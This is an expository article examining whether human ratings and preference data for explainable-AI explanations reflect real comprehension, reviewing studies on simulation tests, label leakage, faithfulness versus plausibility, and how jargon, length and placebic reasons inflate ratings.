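# Do human ratings and preference data show that people understand AI explanations?

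## Explanations, raters and what there is to understand

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. It produces explanations, which are texts, pictures or scores that accompany a model's output and should show a reader where that output came from. Developers often judge explanations by asking people, called raters, to rate one or choose the better of two. People then tend to treat a high rating as evidence of understanding. That inference may sometimes be correct, but an invented case shows how it can fail.

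Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and the refusal comes with two explanations. The first is a letter: "After a careful review of your full financial profile, including income, employment and credit history, we are unable to offer this loan at present." The second is a rule: "Refused. Debt payments are 46% of monthly income; the limit is 40%." The bank shows both to a hundred people, and seventy prefer the letter, which is warmer and sounds more thorough. The bank then gives each explanation to a new group of readers and asks them to predict the model's decisions on twenty new applications, half of which the model refuses. Those who read the rule get eighteen right, while those who read the letter get about ten, which is no better than guessing.

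A real experiment comes close to this. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), participants had to choose the best age to start drawing a US Social Security pension. Some got no explanation, some got a placebic one (text that looks like an explanation but carries no useful information), and some got an explanation they could act on. The last group clearly outperformed the other two on objective measures of what they had learned, yet people rated the placebic and actionable explanations as equally satisfying. This result is milder than the invented case, because these participants showed no preference, while the bank's raters were wrong.

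### Four kinds of explanation

Feature attribution is among the most common kinds of explanation. It gives each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, a score for how much it contributed to the prediction (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*). Software usually displays the scores as a heatmap over the input. For the loan, the scores might be 0.71 for debt payments, 0.18 for income and 0.02 for years at address.

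A free-text rationale is a justification in ordinary prose: "She already owes too much for what she earns." *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of datasets of explanations, notes that such texts need not keep to the words of the input, which makes them more expressive than highlighting and generally easier to read. (Part of the literature uses "rationale" for the highlighted words themselves.)

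A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model produces before or with its answer. For example, a model might write, "Income is 3,000 a month. Debt payments are 1,380. That is 46%, above the limit, so refuse." The format doesn't guarantee that a trace is a record of how the model got to its answer, even though it looks like one.

Unlike the other explanations, a description of an internal feature explains part of a model rather than a particular decision. Researchers use an auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the activity inside a model into many components, each active on only some texts. They call these components features, the same word used for inputs such as income. A description is a short label for one component, such as "mentions of overdue payments". In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model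 writes each label, in at most 20 words, from snippets of ten documents sorted by how strongly the feature responds to them. A label can fit those snippets but fail to describe how the feature behaves on other texts, as the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) illustrates.

### The text, the model and the right answer

"People understand the explanation" can mean at least three things. A reader may understand what the explanation's sentences mean, or what a red patch on a heatmap stands for. A reader may understand how the model behaves, and so can predict its decisions. Or a reader may be able to tell whether the model's answer is right.

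Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, put the last two into notation. For an input *x*, *f*(*x*) is the true answer, *g*(*x*) is the model's answer, and the model's error *z*(*x*) is 1 where the two answers differ and 0 where they agree. Each reader has an approximate version of all three functions, and the distance between the reader's version and the real one measures that reader's understanding. Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 studies with human participants and knew of no quantitative behavioural measure unrelated to *f*, *g* or *z*. On a yes-or-no question, *f* and *z* are nearly equivalent, because anyone who knows the model's answer and whether it was wrong also knows the right answer.

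In the loan case, a person can easily have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. Someone who has read the letter may be able to paraphrase all of it but not predict what the model will do with the next applicant, while someone who has read the rule can predict refusal after refusal without knowing whether 40% is a sensible limit or whether this applicant would have repaid. She might have, since her debt may be a student loan with two payments left. An experienced loan officer who notices this understands that the model's answer is wrong, even without having read either explanation or knowing anything about how the model works.

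There is experimental evidence for one of these gaps. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 1,250 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments, most of them with the help of a simple pricing model. The model used either two facts about each apartment or eight, and some participants saw its weights while others saw only its outputs. People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at predicting its estimates. But the model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake *less* than those who could not, and a second experiment with 750 new people found the same result. Information overload is the likely reason, because the difference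 nearly disappeared when a later experiment pointed out the unusual apartments.

The kind of understanding that matters depends on the reader. According to Chen and colleagues, a loan officer mainly needs the right answer. An applicant may care more about how the model decides and where it errs, since she may want to appeal. An auditor has to know whether the model's behaviour and errors comply with the law. When raters are not told which kind of understanding to judge, each has to pick one.

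The word "comprehension" needs defining for the same reason. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) uses it only for "knowing that" something is so, and uses "enabledness" for "knowing how" to do or decide something. Here comprehension covers both and means whatever a reader can correctly do or say because of an explanation. Perceived understanding is separate and means how well readers *feel* they have understood.

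### Faithfulness and plausibility

People confuse two properties of explanations, faithfulness and plausibility, with comprehension and with each other. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. The bank's letter is plausible, but we don't know whether it is faithful. The rule is faithful if the model compares debt with income, but not if the model uses postcode and the rule happens to fit this applicant.

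It is easy to build a system whose explanations are plausible but not faithful. A text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will produce explanations like the ones people write, but nothing guarantees that they reflect what the classifier did. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about this combination. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

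Their argument about raters is blunt: people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. What human judgement measures is plausibility. Nor does it help to check whether users make better decisions with the explanation than without. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the silly-looking heatmaps, and their decisions would improve, although no heatmap ever reflected the model's reasoning. (They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since each one simplifies, and would rather treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.)

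A faithful explanation does not guarantee understanding either, because it can present the right information in a form from which readers fail to extract it. Baer and colleagues generated wavy curves, each containing a small artificial peak or valley that determined its class, and told participants that an AI was classifying the curves. Because there was no real model, the researchers knew exactly which part of each curve mattered and could highlight it precisely. The 51 participants who saw these correct heatmaps practised on twenty curves and then predicted the class of twenty more. They averaged 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Of these participants, 23 got at least 80% right, while many of the rest stayed near chance. Only 14 could name the rule afterwards. The heatmaps showed participants the relevant part of each curve, but they still had to work out which feature of it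 determined the class. Some never did, and described only the colours when asked what pattern the AI used.

The amount of information is another obstacle. In the apartment study, the eight-fact model with all its weights displayed was the hardest of the four versions to predict. Exact notation can also be hard to understand. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people a set of formal logical constraints on a game-playing agent and asked whether the constraints would keep it safe and let it finish its task. Although the constraints were precise and complete, people judged them correctly only 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve the constraints, so they were more accurate on sound ones than on faulty ones.

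### How raters record a judgement

Most ratings are either Likert scales or pairwise choices. A Likert scale presents a statement, such as "This explanation helps me understand the decision", and the rater marks how much they agree, often on five steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Baer and colleagues used five such statements from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a questionnaire that is popular in the field but, as they point out, still lacks psychometric validation. In a pairwise choice, the rater sees two explanations and picks the better one. This avoids the problem that one person's "agree" is another's "strongly agree", but it doesn't record how much better the chosen explanation was, and the rater still picks one when both are useless. Records of such choices are called preference data, and developers also use them to train models.

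Ratings and preference comparisons are attractive because they are cheap and fast, and the same question fits any explanation. A comprehension test, meaning a task with known right answers, needs new cases, the model's output on each, and people willing to work through them. In the curve experiment, each person made forty predictions and was paid £3, and the median time was about twelve minutes. A rater can compare two heatmaps in seconds, and nobody has to prepare an answer key. The difference is decisive for a company that wants judgements on many thousands of explanations.

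Researchers measure both subjective and objective understanding, but seldom in the same study. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 user studies. In its overview, 22 studies measured subjective understanding, by questionnaire or rating, and 25 measured objective understanding, for instance by having people predict the model's output. Only nine did both. Across the survey, explanations increased people's sense that they understood, but had mixed effects on tested understanding.

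### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) provides the standard classification of ways to evaluate an explanation. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task. For example, loan officers decide on actual applications with and without the explanation, and the researcher checks whether they catch more errors with it. This gives the strongest evidence and costs the most. Human-grounded evaluation also tests people, but simplifies the task so that lay participants can stand in for trained specialists. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes some property of the explanation, such as how few factors it mentions, and uses it as a cheaper proxy for the measure that matters. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated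 the kind of model in question.

The middle level of Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, human-grounded evaluation, includes both ratings and comprehension tests. They list pairwise choice, as a "basic face-validity test made quantitative", alongside tasks in which people must predict a model's output or say what would change it. A paper can therefore truthfully report a human-grounded evaluation even if its only test was asking people which explanation they liked.

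Most papers do not get even that far. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. Of these, 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people, such as "user interview" or "human feedback". The team read all 253, set 16 aside as off topic, and found that 128 had run some kind of human study, or 0.7% of the total. (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, gives 126 in its news report.)

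The figure is probably too low. The search covered titles and abstracts, so a paper that mentioned its user study only in the body counted as having none. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five evaluated with users. They argue that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. But a count of human studies is little help in judging how many tested comprehension. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. In many, participants only said whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no, or chose between it and an alternative with obvious grammatical or logical mistakes.

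## How comprehension is tested

Researchers can easily get the answer key for comprehension questions about a model's behavior by running the model. For questions about whether the model is right, they need an outside record, such as one showing which borrowers repaid their loans. Readers can show what they have understood in at least five ways: predicting the model's output, predicting the effect of a change, finding a mistake, stating the model's rule, or doing a task later without help.

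### Forward simulation

In forward simulation, the reader sees an input, such as a loan application, and predicts what the model will output. The score is the share of predictions that match the model's outputs, even when those outputs are wrong. *ConSim* (2025) divides the procedure into three phases. Readers first get a description of the task, sometimes with a general explanation of the model. They then study example inputs and the model's outputs, with or without an explanation of each output. Finally, they predict the model's outputs on new inputs.

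Studies differ in whether participants can see the explanations while they predict. In the curve experiment, Baer and colleagues showed a heatmap on every test curve and withheld only the feedback that had followed each practice prediction. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, also withheld the explanations. Their participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples, this time with explanations added, and predicted the same new inputs again. Both times they had to predict from memory, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned.

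A raw score means little, because people may predict a simple model well without any explanation. The useful quantity is the gain:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose a reader correctly predicts whether a bank will approve or refuse an application in 12 of 20 cases without explanations and in 15 of 20 with them. Accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, a gain of 15 percentage points. Rong and colleagues point out that if researchers leave out the test without explanations and only compare several explanations with one another, one will always score highest, even if none of them helps.

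Three extra correct answers could easily be luck. Hase and Bansal had roughly 180 to 320 responses behind each of their estimates, and the 95% margins were still about 8 to 13 points either way. They attribute any improvement to the explanations, but it could also come from practice, because their participants had studied the 16 examples a second time. A control group that repeats the examples without explanations would separate the two effects.

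Forward simulation measures how well a reader knows the model's behaviour, *g*. It does not test whether the reader can tell when the model is wrong or explain why it refuses someone.

### Gains without comprehension

A gain can also be large and real but have nothing to do with understanding the model. The simplest case is when the explanation contains the answer. If it reads "We refused this application because the applicant owes too much", a reader can copy the word "refused" and score a point. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this label leakage, where the label is the class that the model outputs. They estimate that human-written explanations leak the label about 85% of the time in a set of common-sense questions and about 97% of the time in a set about how two sentences relate. LIME, a widely used feature-attribution method, can also leak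 the label because it displays the model's predicted probability along with its scores.

To detect leakage, Hase and colleagues hide the input and check whether the explanation alone is enough to predict the output. If it is, the case counts as leaking. They then work out the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking cases and average the two:

leakage-adjusted score = ½ × (gain on leaking cases + gain on non-leaking cases)

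Suppose the explanations leak the answer on 10 of the 20 loan applications. On those 10, the reader goes from 7 right to 10 right by copying the answer. On the other 10, the reader gets 5 right both times. The total still rises from 12 to 15, but the whole gain comes from copying.

The adjusted score does not show this, because the average of 30 and 0 is 15, the same as the raw gain. Averaging changes the result only when the two groups differ in size, by keeping a large leaking group from outweighing a small non-leaking one. It also works badly when nearly all explanations leak. If 97 in 100 do, half the score depends on three cases, and *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that heavy leakage can defeat the adjustment. Reporting the two groups' gains separately is safer.

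Common sense can also produce a false gain. Suppose the bank's model is right about 18 of the 20 applicants, and a reader ignores the model and judges for themselves who will repay. The reader matches the model whenever both are right or both are wrong. If the reader's accuracy is *a*, the model's is *m*, and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected match is *am* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*). Here *m* is 90%, so if the explanations make the reader better at judging borrowers and raise *a* from 62.5% to about 81%, the expected match rises from 60% to 75%. The reader shows the same 15-point gain without having learned anything about the model.

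Hase and Bansal prevent this by balancing the test so that the model is right on half the inputs and wrong on the other half. With *m* at 50%, the formula gives 50% whatever *a* is, so a reader who only judges borrowers does no better than chance. Not every study does this. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used 20 samples from each of two text datasets, on which every model tested was right 80% to 90% of the time. A participant who knew the right answers could have matched the models' answers that often without reading the explanations.

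Prior expectations can also make a model easy to predict. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski et al. (2026) found that participants predicted algorithms with 85% accuracy when three conditions were met, and with 54% accuracy otherwise. The conditions were that people could readily think of the concept behind the algorithm, that the concept formed a single idea, and that the algorithm applied it much as they would. Such predictability is useful, but an explanation shown to the 85% group should be credited only with any accuracy it adds.

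### Counterfactual simulation

In counterfactual simulation, participants see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the model's output for a changed version of the input. One of Hase and Bansal's items was a film review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which their model had classified as positive. The changed version was "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", and participants predicted whether the model would still call it positive, which it did. Half the changes altered the model's output, so a participant who always answered "no change" would score 50%. Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested a more demanding version, in which participants edit the input themselves until the output changes.

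There is a philosophical case for this kind of test. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018), people understand that something happened for a given reason to the extent that they can say what would have happened if things had been different, provided the reason is reasonably accurate. For example, an applicant who understands that the bank refused her because debt takes up 46% of her income should expect that a smaller debt would help and that a new postcode would make no difference.

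The test also makes leakage less likely, because the explanation is about one input and the question is about another. Partly for this reason, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the written explanations of language models. (The first author is not the Chen of the *f*, *g* and *z* notation.) A language model reads an explanation and writes related questions, ten per explanation in one of the paper's two datasets. People then judge whether the explanation implies an answer to each question. If a model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader should predict that it will also say yes to "Can penguins fly?", even though the reader knows that penguins can't, because the task is to predict the model's answer. Readers use their own knowledge only to fill gaps, for instance that a penguin is a bird. If the explanation doesn't imply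 any answer, the question is discarded.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues compute two measures from the questions that remain:

simulation precision = the share of the reader's predictions that match the model's actual answers

simulation generality = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of these questions

Suppose a reader can use the explanation about birds to predict the model's answers to eight of ten questions, and six of those predictions are right. Precision is 6/8, or 75%. Generality depends on how similar the eight questions are. One measure of similarity is the number of words two questions share, divided by the number of distinct words across the two, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one word out of three, so their similarity is ⅓. If all eight questions differ only in the bird, generality is 1 − ⅓, or ⅔. Replacing one with "Could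 a robin cross a river without a bridge?" would raise generality, because the reader can predict that answer from the explanation too and the wording is quite different.

Neither precision nor generality counts the questions that dropped out. An explanation that settled only two of the ten questions could score 100% on precision, and well on generality if those two differed enough. Hase and Bansal had participants predict every item so that very narrow explanations would not have this advantage. Precision also has no baseline, so some correct predictions may be guesses. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a version in which people predict first without the explanations and then with them, which measures the gain from the explanations.

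Deciding which questions to drop is partly subjective. One model explained why a monkey would not outlive a human by comparing their average lifespans, 20 years and 80. Some readers thought this explanation settled whether turtles can outlive sharks, because it showed how the model answers such questions. Others disagreed because it gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks. Agreement between readers was moderate on one dataset and only fair on the other.

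Like forward simulation, this test measures knowledge of *g*, but mostly for inputs close to the one explained. Readers can also learn strategies that score well without relying on the explanations, as some participants did on a counterfactual task in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024). Computer-made changes may also produce inputs that no one would write, as Hase and Bansal admit of their film reviews.

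### Finding and locating an error

In one type of test, the reader sees the model's answer, usually with an explanation, and judges whether the answer is right. If the explanation has several steps, the reader can also mark the first wrong step. Take a reasoning trace that says, "Income is 3,000 a month. Debt payments are 1,080. That is 46%, above the limit, so refuse." The correct figure is 36%. A reader who merely suspects a mistake can correctly judge the answer wrong, but must pick the third sentence to locate the error. If half the answers in the test are right, guessing gives 50% accuracy on verdicts, while picking one of the three sentences at random finds the error a third of the time.

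Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022), in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, asked 50 people only to judge whether a system's answers were correct. The 100 questions each needed more than one fact, as in asking when the band that sang "With Or Without You" formed. The explanation consisted of simpler questions (which band was it, and when did it form?) with the system's answers to them. Participants judged 58.17% of answers correctly when they saw only the main question and answer, and 63.50% when they also saw the simpler questions and their answers. Seeing the simpler questions without answers did not help. Participants in these conditions did not get the source text, so they could not look up the answer themselves.

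The researchers chose 50 questions that the system got right and 50 that it got wrong. On the full set of 676 questions, the system was right 91% of the time. Someone who trusted every answer would therefore do very well in ordinary use but score 50% on the test. The even split makes it possible to measure how well people find errors, but the percentages are a poor guide to how often the same people would be misled in practice.

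Error-finding measures knowledge of *z*, the model's error, and on yes-or-no questions it also measures knowledge of *f*, the right answer. It can fail to measure knowledge of *g* at all, since a fan of the band can find the error without knowing anything about the system. Scores also depend heavily on what readers already know. Chen, Feng and colleagues prove, within their framework, that explanations derived from a model can improve people's knowledge of *g* but cannot improve their knowledge of *f* or *z* unless people already have relevant knowledge. The bank's rule, for example, contains no information about whether borrowers above the limit repay. When the researchers removed such prior knowledge in an experiment, participants agreed with the model more often. A reader who understands the model well may therefore score low because they know little about lending.

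### Stating the rule

A researcher can also ask readers to describe the model's rule in their own words, then check their answers against the actual rule. This measures whether they know *g* as a general rule rather than case by case. Describing the rule can be harder than noticing that something is wrong. In one study that Rong and colleagues list, people detected biased decisions with 88.9% accuracy but described the bias correctly only 66.7% of the time.

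Scoring a comprehension test requires correct answers, which can be hard to get. Baer and colleagues knew the rule because they invented it, but nobody has a short, correct statement of the rule a large neural network follows. Researchers can instead ask narrower questions, such as which features the model uses or whether raising one of them makes a particular output more likely, and find the answers by running the model on suitable inputs. When people answer in their own words, somebody also has to decide whether "it refuses people who owe too much" deserves full marks when the rule is a 40% limit on debt payments.

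Readers may also recite a rule they cannot use. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) compares this to passing an exam with memorised answers and then failing a related problem. Someone can copy down "debt payments above 40% of income" without being able to work out the percentage for a new applicant. Conversely, some participants in the curve experiment predicted well but named the wrong pattern. They may have had a skill they couldn't put into words, or followed a different pattern that happened to give the same answers.

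### Doing a later task alone

In this test, readers first work through some cases with the explanations. The researcher then takes away the explanations and the model and gives the readers new cases to do alone. The researcher scores them by comparing their accuracy on the new cases with that of a group who practised for as long without explanations. For example, trainee loan officers might spend a morning with the bank's model and its explanations, then judge applications by themselves in the afternoon.

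Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which people identified architectural styles with the help of an AI and its written explanations. Incorrect explanations made people less accurate both while they worked with the AI and when they later did the task alone, so they had evidently learned something wrong from the explanations. A test given only while the explanation is on the screen cannot detect this lasting harm.

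If the later task is scored on right answers, it measures people's knowledge of *f* and may have little to do with the model. People would do well after reading a good textbook, or an unfaithful explanation that happened to teach the subject well. The task also depends on memory, so it is a harsh test of explanations that people will always have in front of them. For example, an auditor who can open the bank's documentation at any time doesn't need to memorize it.

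### Tests are proxies too

A defender of ratings can object that these tests, like ratings, are only proxies for understanding. People can pass through luck, memory or a shortcut, and they can fail because they are tired or bad at arithmetic. In the Sim2Real study, forward prediction took so much mental arithmetic that, even without time pressure, only the best participants did better with the kinds of explanation that should have helped. The choice of test can also change the result. Rong and colleagues describe a study in which differences between explanations appeared when participants had to change a model's output, but not in forward simulation. They call all such tests "proxy tasks" and warn that even slight differences between the test and the real task may invalidate the findings.

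A comprehension test has answers that readers can get wrong, so it can show when an explanation has failed, although a high score does not prove understanding. Readers who tried to predict decisions from the bank's letter failed, whereas no result could have shown that the raters who preferred the letter were mistaken about their own preference. Researchers can also check whether the test itself works. When Chen, Zhong and colleagues forced a model to defend an answer it had not chosen, simulation precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. If it had stayed the same, they would have known that their measure could not distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

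How much a high score proves depends on what understanding is. Baer and colleagues use an abilities-based account, in which an ability such as predicting the model's behaviour is evidence of understanding, but no single ability is the whole of it. Other abilities include recognising what an output means, judging whether it is adequate, explaining it and changing it. On this account, the person who predicts the curves can still misname the pattern, because prediction and explanation are separate abilities. Some philosophers would reply that understanding is a state of mind and that abilities are only signs of it. They may be right, but an explanation has to be useful to someone, and its usefulness depends on what that person can do. The most relevant test is counterfactual simulation for the refused applicant and error-finding for the loan officer.

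## What makes people rate an explanation highly

People can give the same rating for many reasons. In the invented loan case, most raters preferred the bank's letter to the more useful rule. The letter was longer, sounded thorough and was phrased like a reason. Experiments have tested influences like these, usually by changing one property of a text and seeing how people's judgements change.

### Length

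In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely a language model's answers were to be right. Each participant saw 40 exam or trivia questions with the model's answers and explanations. In one experiment, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest gave no reason, only a line such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

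Longer explanations made people more confident in both right and wrong answers, but no better at telling them apart. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability with the AUC, which here is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare line, and the statistical evidence favoured no difference between them.

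These participants knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they disagreed, they were right only 33% of the time. Experts might get more out of a long explanation. Confidence in an answer also differs from a rating of the explanation, since a reader can trust an answer and still find the explanation tedious. The result applies most directly to raters who are asked how convincing an explanation is.

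### Technical vocabulary

*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. The explanations were about science rather than AI, but the participants, like people who rate AI explanations, knew little about what was being explained.

One question was why some candy sparks when crushed. A circular explanation, which only restates what it should explain, read: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." A second version added jargon about charged leptons colliding and the light taking the form of electromagnetic waves. A third replaced plain words with jargon, keeping the text about as long as the original. Other groups read minimal explanations, which gave part of the mechanism, or complete ones, which gave every step. All participants rated how satisfying and how comprehensible the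 texts were, from 1 to 7. The table shows the average rating of the plain version and how much jargon changed it.

| Explanation | Satisfaction, plain text | Jargon added | Jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, plain text | Jargon added | Jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 | 4.25 | −0.10* | −0.48 |
| Minimal | 3.91 | −0.02* | −0.31 | 4.82 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
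| Complete | 4.40 | −0.08* | −0.39 | 5.23 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from no change.

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. Replacing plain words with jargon in those explanations raised satisfaction by 0.40 but lowered comprehensibility by 0.48. The same people would therefore have favoured a different version depending on whether a researcher asked about satisfaction or comprehensibility.

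Even with jargon added, circular explanations averaged about 3.5 for satisfaction, below the 3.9 for plain minimal ones. The comparison is rough because different people rated the two types, but it suggests that jargon is more likely to mislead raters choosing between two poor explanations than between a poor one and a good one.

Cruz and Lombrozo think that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. To check that readers weren't learning something from the technical terms, the researchers scrambled the letters, turning "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" into "dryholysis and egenacidosis". People still found the explanations with scrambled terms more satisfying than the plain versions, and thought they had fewer gaps. Jargon also made the writer seem like an expert, but it did so for complete explanations as well as circular ones, so apparent expertise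 can't easily explain why only the circular ones became more satisfying.

The researchers then tried to undo the effect with two exercises, each of which removed roughly half of it. In one experiment, participants rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds on a follow-up question that only the complete explanation answered, and rated the original again. For circular explanations, the advantage of jargon fell from about 0.95 points to about 0.55. In another experiment, participants wrote their own explanations before rating the originals again, and the advantage fell from about 1.1 points to about 0.5.

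Participants had also expected to write better explanations after reading jargon. In a subsample of 374 people, only 22% of the explanations they wrote after reading jargon contained any. New readers rated the explanations with jargon 0.92 points higher in quality than explanations written after plain texts, but did not reliably rate the ones without jargon any higher.

None of these experiments tested comprehension with questions that had right answers. "Comprehensible" here means that readers felt they understood. The results therefore show that the two kinds of rating diverged, but not which one better matches how readers would have done on a test.

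### The presence of a reason

A placebic explanation has even less content than a circular one with jargon, since it tells readers nothing new. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested such explanations in teaching two chess tactics, the fork and the pin. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, did up to ten practice puzzles, and a program recommended the right move after each mistake. One group got only the recommendation. Another also got a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous," though they already knew that the program recommended the best move. The third got the recommendation with an actionable explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then did up to five test puzzles without help.

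The score for each puzzle combined accuracy and speed:

score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

The actionable group averaged 0.129 on the test, the score for finding the two correct moves in 30 seconds. The group without explanations averaged 0.110 and the placebic group 0.102. Only the difference between the actionable and placebic groups was statistically significant. That result comes from a heavily filtered sample, because the researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes, which left 70 people.

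In the survey afterwards, the three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice or the program, or in their ratings of the explanations' explanatory power. The actionable group tended to rate explanatory power lower than the placebic group did. But with only about thirty people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

The Social Security experiment in *Beyond Satisfaction* is by the same team as the chess study but shares no data with it. It had a different task and 189 participants, in three groups of 63, from a different platform, Prolific. But the two studies have similar designs and surveys, so any weakness in these could affect both.

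Participants chose ages at which to start a pension, and the test measured how many years each choice was from the best age. An actionable explanation might say that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. The placebic version said only that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits. The average error was 2.52 years with actionable explanations, 3.05 with placebic ones and 2.87 without an explanation. The actionable group was clearly more accurate than the placebic group. It also earned larger accuracy bonuses than the group without explanations, but the difference in error between these two groups fell just short of significance.

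The survey result is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Participants were surveyed on their satisfaction with the program, their satisfaction with the practice, and explanatory power. Each rating was the average of a participant's agreement with three statements. A statistical test for equality showed that the placebic and actionable groups were equally satisfied with the program, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. For the other two ratings, the study established neither a difference nor equality between the groups.

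The wording of the statements may explain some of this. Two of the three statements about the program were about whether people had enjoyed it or enjoyed working with it, and the program's rating had almost no correlation with test error (−0.07). People rated the practice on whether it had prepared them for the test, and that rating correlated with lower test error (−0.39), as did explanatory power (−0.32). However, participants saw their errors during the test and filled in the survey afterwards, so they may partly have been rating their own performance.

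Neither study found that people were more satisfied with a placebic explanation than with none. This counts against the idea that any reason at all pleases people, which the team had expected to confirm. Other evidence is mixed. In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, a short reason raised confidence compared with a bare answer. Shymanski and colleagues cite a small study of a nutrition app in which placebic explanations raised trust about as much as real ones, while *Beyond Satisfaction* describes another study in which they raised trust only when they seemed to come from a human. The team's two studies better support a narrower claim, that people often don't rate an explanation lower for being empty. This makes placebic text a useful control, including in experiments where language models replace human readers.

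### What the rater already believes

An explanation can also score well because it matches what the rater expected. Most people think debt should matter to a lender, so "Refused because of high debt" sounds right before anyone has checked what the model does. "Refused because of your postcode" sounds wrong, even if it accurately describes a badly designed model.

There is less direct evidence for the influence of expectations than for that of jargon. Shymanski and colleagues report that, in an image classification study by Nourani and colleagues, heatmap explanations that went against people's expectations could lower their estimate of the model's accuracy. However, people's opinion of the model may differ from their opinion of the heatmap. Lowering the estimate may also be sensible, because a model that uses the wrong part of a picture is probably less reliable.

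This becomes a problem when a developer uses the ratings to choose between explanations. Suppose one explanation reveals that the bank's model uses postcodes, and another hides this by mentioning only debt. Raters who dislike the use of postcodes may give the first explanation a lower rating, even though it is the one an auditor most needs.

### The feeling of having understood

People often misjudge how much they have understood, which can make it hard for raters to correct for these influences. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called one such error the illusion of explanatory depth. In their procedure, as described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated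 themselves again. In several versions of the experiment, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before.

The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. A general tendency to give slightly lower ratings when asked a second time would not explain this difference.

One possible cause is that people mistake knowing how to use a thing for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker. They want to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, a loan applicant who learns from the bank's website how to apply, upload documents and appeal could think she understands the system, even though she may have no idea how it decides.

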